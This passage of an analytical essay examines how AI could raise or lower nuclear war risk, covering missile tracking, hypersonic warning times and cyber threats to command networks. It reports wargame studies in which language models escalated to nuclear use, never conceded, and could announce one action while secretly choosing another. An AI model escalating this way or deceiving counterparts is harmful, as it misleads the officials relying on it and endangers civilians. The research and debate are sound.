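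Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran almost the opposite experiment, with no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced its intended action and secretly chose one, which could be different. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

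At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini deliberately chose it, once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. GPT-5.2's choices were already dangerous, but because of the accidents, the number of full nuclear wars is a poor measure of what the models chose.

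The game also encouraged aggression. Every match produced a winner, and in 12 of the 21 games the models had a deadline, after which a losing position became a final defeat. A real leader who was losing could accept a bad settlement and still have a country. On ChinaTalk, when McGuire mentioned studies in which AI was quicker than people to use nuclear weapons, the host replied that human players often use them on the last day of a wargame too. Vaddi said this depends on what the organisers want to test, since some games need a nuclear strike to study what comes next.

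Payne's game had no human players, so he could not show that people would have been more careful. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. This is better evidence that models behave differently from people, though the experts were also playing a game.

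The King's College results are more useful for separating the effect of the situation from that of the software. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, where its median highest score on the escalation scale was 175, about the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, its median rose to 900, beyond a threat of strategic attack. Against the other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. A skeptic could fairly take this as evidence that the situation matters more than the software.

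But the choice of model also mattered. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat of strategic attack in a game that lasted 16 turns. This difference seems to fit the multiplication objection better than the view that politics decides everything, though each comparison rests on very few games. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

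If a government used such a model to advise officials, the change in GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline would matter more than the total number of nuclear strikes. Testers who tried the model only in open-ended crises would have found it restrained, perhaps too restrained. They might not have learned how it behaved as time ran out until they faced a real crisis with a deadline.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay writes that the King's College results, which come from abstract scenarios, offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Keay runs his own nuclear simulations with language models, which he gives military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. He has run hundreds of repetitions of detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030.

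Keay's models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, well before their country faced destruction. They usually kept the strikes limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay says his tabletop exercises and political analysis also suggested that nuclear use is most plausible at the point of regional defeat.

His criticism of the abstract game is persuasive, but his own results need similar caution. A model that has been given doctrine and wargaming lessons may reproduce their assumptions, so its agreement with human exercises is not fully independent evidence. The commentary also gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred. Running a simulation hundreds of times shows precisely what the model does, but real leaders could still behave differently every time.

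Keay expects AI to affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation. He sees this as a chance to test assumptions before a crisis, and it could be. But officials could also conclude from AI simulations that a limited nuclear war would probably stay limited, and plan for one with more confidence. Doctrine would then be the immediate cause of the added risk, but AI would have influenced that doctrine.

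## AI outside nuclear command: tracking weapons, conventional war and cyberattack

The main difficulty for the broad claim that AI will change nuclear war risk only marginally is that a nuclear organisation can keep AI out of its own command system, but not out of its rivals' satellites, aircraft or hacking units. Even if the Chinese officers in charge of mobile missiles rejected machine learning, American analysts could still use it to look for those missiles.

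### Can AI find hidden missiles?

States protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike by putting them in reinforced silos (hardening) and by hiding them in submarines or on trucks (concealment). *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining both methods. Lieber attributes this to much more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

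AI could help an attacker find missile launchers by analyzing intelligence that people don't have time to review. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more satellite data and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures for training a model. If the model narrowed down where a launcher might be, an attacker would need fewer warheads to destroy it.

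An attacker has to see a launcher, recognise it and hit it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, find that seeing is becoming much easier. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together about 30% of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a plan for 21 radar satellites that the Congressional Budget Office examined in 2007 would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. Those satellites could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites planned in 2007, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch continuously. Most of this progress comes from cheap satellites and would continue without AI.

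Machine learning matters most in recognising the launcher, which is also the step where the defender has the most ways to deceive an attacker. Crews can hide launchers under nets, build decoys or disguise the real ones. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary semi-truck. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other trucks on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state may not practise all its deceptions in peacetime, so an attacker could not be confident that its software would work against them in a war.

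Hitting a mobile launcher is difficult because it can move during the 20 to 40 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Doubling its speed quadruples the area. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use other roads or drive off-road. Attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each. At three dozen each, it would take 3,600, nearly the entire American arsenal. An attacker could use fewer if it sent new locations to missiles in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with them.

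Submarines are even harder to find. Radar satellites might detect the surface waves from a shallow, fast submarine, but only if the operators already knew where to look. At five knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine makes no detectable waves. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Shanahan warns, however, that a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably locate submerged submarines.

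Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, doubts that AI will give the side searching for weapons a decisive advantage over the side hiding them. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of his book, *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that mobility, ambiguity and complicated surroundings still help forces avoid detection, despite advances in automated targeting and in combining sensor data. The book also introduces "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to deceive an enemy and add to its uncertainty. But Geist only partly supports the skeptical view, because he also argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence and stability even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable.

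Launchers are easier to find than they were, so Lieber and Press seem right about the direction of change. But Fetter and Sankaran give good reasons to think that finding and destroying every launcher at once is still a long way off.

### The arithmetic of 100 launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys every launcher it finds. If the attacker finds each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that it finds them all is *p*¹⁰⁰.

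| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, independently | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99%, independently | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9%, independently | 0.1 | 90% |
| 95% on average, with a shared hiding method | 5 | 81% |

The first row supports the skeptical view. Even a system that finds 19 launchers out of 20 would have less than one chance in 100 of disarming the country. If it found 99% of launchers, the attack would still be more likely to fail than succeed.

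These results depend on each launcher's chance of escaping being independent of the others', which is unlikely in practice. Crews in the same force train together and use similar nets, tunnels and radio procedures. If the attacker's software learns to recognise one of these methods, it may find every launcher that uses that method.

In the last row, there is a 90% chance that the software has learned the shared method, in which case it finds each launcher with a probability of 99.9%. In the other 10% of cases, the method still works and the software finds each launcher with a probability of only 51%. On average five launchers survive, as in the first row, but the chance of finding all of them rises from 0.6% to 81%, so a defender who looked only at the average would badly underestimate the danger.

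The attacker would not know whether its software had really learned the method. If it had not, about 49 launchers would survive. The attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand, so its 90% figure would be a guess. A skeptic can fairly argue that few leaders would bet their country on such a guess. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, raised the same doubt in the 80,000 Hours interview when she asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

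Analysts disagree about whether five surviving launchers would deter an attack. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academics hold that an attack is suicidal if even a small part of the enemy's force survives, so going from 80% to 95% gains nothing useful. The other school, which has long shaped American policy, values "damage limitation" because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, software that improved the odds without guaranteeing success could make a president's nuclear threats more credible.

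Missile defence could make this worse, since it works best against a few missiles. If each of five surviving missiles had an 80% chance of being shot down, the defence would stop all five about a third of the time. AI might help it tell warheads from decoys, but opponents have good reason to hide or falsify the data it would learn from. The retaliating country can also add decoys more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors.

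### Fear of tracking can come first

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) expect deterrence to survive AI, but they worry about what governments will do to protect it. A government that thinks a rival can find its missiles, even if the rival cannot, may build more warheads, put more of them on trucks and tell the crews to drive faster. It may also let crews launch on their own authority, so that they need fewer radio messages that an enemy could intercept. These measures make the force harder to destroy, but faster trucks have more accidents, and giving crews the power to launch weakens negative control.

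These dangers can arise even if the rival's AI does not work or does not exist. Satellites can photograph a new missile field during the years it takes to build, but they could not detect a breakthrough in processing existing data, which could happen within days. A government that cannot tell whether its rival has made such an advance may plan for the worst. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the risk of escalation or an accidental launch would be especially high in countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

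Skeptics can reply that nuclear powers have lived for decades with the risk that rivals could track their weapons. Winter-Levy noted that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. No nuclear war followed, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. Many countermeasures are also cheap, and a country can hang nets over a road or build dummy launchers without matching its rival's AI. Some responses, such as quieter submarines, make a force safer from attack without making an accident more likely.

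This is a good reply if the defender has time to adapt. Winter-Levy expects dangerous "windows" when AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. Slow procurement protects a country from its own bad software, but in these windows it also delays the country's response to threats. A navy that needs 15 years to field a quieter submarine cannot rely on new submarines to counter tracking software that improves every few months, although it can change its patrol routes much sooner. So the skeptic cannot assume that a slow-moving nuclear organisation always reduces the effect of AI.

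### Arms racing and miscalculation

Singer describes arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as three ways AI could lead people into nuclear war, none of which requires software inside a nuclear headquarters.

Singer argues that leaders see the AI arms race as one in which second place is worthless. He contrasts this with earlier races, such as the one between 1908 and 1912, when Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, or 59% as many, and its fleet was still a serious threat. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, or 16%. Singer thinks leaders would never accept gaps that large in AI, and that some fear a rival could pull ahead permanently.

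His evidence, which includes national strategies and statements by leaders, shows that governments are anxious about AI, but not that this anxiety has made any of them more likely to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese figures even suggest a counterargument, since if 600 warheads can deter 3,700, they can probably also deter a country with much better AI, provided that enough of them would survive an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar point about economic power, noting that the United States still struggles to get its way with North Korea despite having an economy nearly 1,000 times as large.

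The worry is more serious if a government expects AI to defeat its deterrent. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. It argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, but that countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back if AGI threatens deterrence. An AI arms race therefore becomes a nuclear danger mainly through fears about missiles, submarines and command networks. A skeptic who could show that these were safe would answer much of Singer's argument.

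Miscalculation is a broader category, in which Singer includes deliberate deception, errors by AI systems, and leaders' mistaken beliefs about what AI can do. Chinese wargames have practised distorting what an enemy's AI perceives. American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. Before the First World War, many officers wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing guns favoured the attacker, and Singer sees a similar belief about AI today.

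The cases of leaders sharing fake images are evidence that AI can fool powerful people, or at least help them to fool others. But ordering a nuclear strike is a much bigger step than sharing a false picture of a battle, and a president would normally hear from intelligence agencies first. Misperception is also much older than AI. In the late 1950s Americans wrongly believed that a "missile gap" favoured the Soviet Union, and pictures from the first spy satellites helped to correct the mistake. Fetter and Sankaran expect better observation from space to make surprises and worst-case guesses less likely. AI that helps analysts to use satellite pictures could prevent some miscalculations.

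That benefit may not extend to AI itself. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how good an AI model is, and Singer doubts that tests of models would reveal how well they perform in battle. Governments could therefore know a great deal about each other's missiles but very little about the software used to search for them.

### What the Iran war shows

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides only limited reliable evidence about AI's effect on conventional war. Singer writes that all sides used AI, and that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Scharre and Depp confirm that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Neither account measures how many of those targets AI found, how many mistakes it made or how the campaign would have gone without it.

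The hunt for Iran's missiles suggests that hidden launchers can keep working for a long time, even when a very capable opponent has drones above them. Singer describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead could destroy them, and quotes an analyst who called it a "90-second war", repeated over several months. American drones could not loiter over Russia or China in peacetime, and air defences would threaten them in a war. A nuclear first strike would also have to destroy every launcher within minutes or hours.

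The war is less reassuring about the future, because months of searching give an attacker practice. Fetter and Sankaran accept that the searching side may learn and adapt during a long conventional war, but they think this is unlikely in the run-up to a nuclear one. However, if a conventional war between nuclear powers lasted for months, one side might learn to find the other's launchers before either had used a nuclear weapon.

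Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not test whether AI-assisted bombing pushes a country towards using them. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that preventing nuclear use during conventional wars will be much harder in the coming decades than most analysts believe. A government that is losing may threaten or use a nuclear weapon to stop the fighting. If AI helped its enemy win faster, the government would reach that point sooner and have less time to find another way out.

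Conventional attacks could also hit nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran note that some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so an attack meant to disrupt a conventional campaign could damage nuclear communications too. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could strike nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It adds that India made such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. But India denied hitting the suspected storage site that drew the most speculation, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

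A skeptic can point out that pilots and planners can make all these mistakes without AI, and that a decisive conventional victory might end a war before it becomes nuclear. Software that identified nuclear sites correctly could also help a careful commander avoid them. How much AI adds to nuclear risk therefore depends on its users' aims, and it adds most if a state deliberately uses conventional weapons to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, because better targeting makes the attack more threatening.

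### Glide weapons and warning time

Singer's third route is machine speed, and his main example is the hypersonic glide weapon. A rocket carries it up, but it soon drops back into the atmosphere and manoeuvres as it glides. Singer writes that such weapons get much closer to their target before anyone detects them, cutting the time to respond from about 15–30 minutes to under ten.

Fetter and Sankaran's analysis supports only part of this. A rocket launches the glide vehicle, so infrared satellites detect the launch as they would any other. They can also detect the vehicle itself, because friction with the air makes it very hot. But the vehicle comes into a ground radar's view much later than a ballistic warhead does, because it flies far lower, at 40 to 50 kilometres.

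Their example is a Russian attack on the American missile base at Minot, North Dakota, on a route that passes almost directly over the warning radar in Greenland. The radar detects the glide vehicle nine minutes later than it would a ballistic warhead, and the vehicle arrives three minutes sooner. For all the silo missiles to escape, the president has to order their launch at least nine minutes before impact. The table combines these figures with Fetter and Sankaran's flight times for 8,500 kilometres. Its last row assumes that satellites report the attack two minutes after launch.

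| Minutes | Ballistic warhead | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight | 31 | 28 |
| Between radar detection and impact | 23 | 11 |
| For a decision after radar confirmation | 14 | 2 |
| For a decision after satellite warning | 20 | 17 |

If the president waits for radar to confirm the attack, as current American doctrine requires before a launch under attack, the time for a decision falls from 14 minutes to two. Singer's single-digit figure is right for that case, and even slightly overstates the time. But the government would still have known of a possible attack for about a quarter of an hour. With satellite warning alone, a glide weapon shortens the president's decision time by only three minutes.

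AI also has little to do with the shorter warning time. Radar detects glide weapons late because they fly low. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads as early as the 1970s, and a ballistic missile on a flattened path would arrive two to four minutes before a glide weapon. Better guidance software might make glide weapons more accurate or harder to intercept, but the shorter warning is poor evidence that AI has increased the risk of nuclear war.

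Skeptics can fairly reply that the two-minute limit applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before they are hit. The limit therefore comes from the option to launch under attack as much as from the weapon. Russia or China would also need hundreds of long-range glide weapons to threaten all 400 American silos.

The American response could create another danger. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might drop the radar requirement and rely on two sets of infrared satellites, one to detect the launch and another to follow the glide vehicle. This would restore most of the lost time. But both sets detect heat, so their reports would be less independent than those of a satellite and a radar, even before any machine-learning system merged them.

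Singer fears more generally that leaders under time pressure will seize on the first idea they hear. He recalls that advisers proposed many of the most dangerous American options early in the Cuban missile crisis and the government later dropped them. This is a strong argument for giving leaders time, but fast battlefield software does not always take that time away. In Iran, forces fought in cycles of seconds or minutes while the war went on for months. The risk is greater when officers have to decide almost at once whether a fast-moving attack threatens their nuclear forces.

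### Cyberattack on nuclear command

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. A skilled intruder might blind a warning system or block a launch order. Even a short delay could give an attacker time to hunt for submarines and mobile launchers.

AI's hacking ability is improving quickly. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported rapid progress in the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own. OpenAI, which grades its models' cyber capability under its own safety rules, gave new models higher grades in 2026 than it had given any earlier model. Both findings concern computer systems in general, and neither shows that a model could break into a nuclear command network.

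Old equipment gives some protection against such models. A hacker cannot reach a 1970s computer over the internet if it is not connected, and modern malware would not run on it. The attacker would need an insider's help, a corrupted spare part or access during maintenance. But isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive.

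As governments replace this equipment, largely over the next decade, some of the protection will be lost. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the risk of cyberattack could grow as command systems move from analogue and wired equipment to digital. If equipment accepts frequent updates, an intruder can get in through them. But modern systems also have stronger encryption than the old ones, and software that watches for intruders. Defenders can use AI to look for flaws before the new equipment enters service, and whether it is safer than the old equipment depends on how well they do this.

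Shared software may be the largest new weakness. If a launch order travels by four routes, and an intruder has a 20% chance of blocking each one independently, the chance of blocking all four is 0.16%. If the routes also share software, and the intruder has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in it that disables them all, the total rises to about 2.2%, nearly 14 times as high. Large groups of small satellites carry a similar risk. Fetter and Sankaran expect them to withstand anti-satellite weapons far better than a few large satellites would, because an enemy cannot easily shoot down thousands. But if they all run the same program, one flaw could affect every satellite.

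Such an attack still faces considerable practical obstacles. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear networks are probably among a state's best protected, and that an intruder who stays inside one long enough to be useful may be caught. The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network. It would have to build a copy from incomplete intelligence, and would not know whether the copy was accurate until the attack began.

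A hacker who cut London or Moscow off from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letters may instruct them to strike back. Russia may still have Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to enable retaliation if the leadership were destroyed.

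This is a strong answer, and the skeptics' best, to the fear of a disarming cyberattack, but it works less well against the fear that an intrusion will start a war by mistake. A spy who breaks into a command network to read its messages may leave the same traces as a saboteur preparing to shut it down, and an officer who finds those traces during a crisis may have little time to work out which it was. If AI makes hacking cheaper, more governments and perhaps criminal groups could attempt such intrusions, so officers would face this problem more often and find it harder to identify who was responsible.

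Governments may also weaken their controls over nuclear weapons because they expect to be hacked. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that a state worried about its command network may cut the number of steps needed for a counterattack. If AI leads more governments to believe that their networks will fail in a war, they could also give more launch authority to people lower in the chain of command, even if no one ever hacks those networks.
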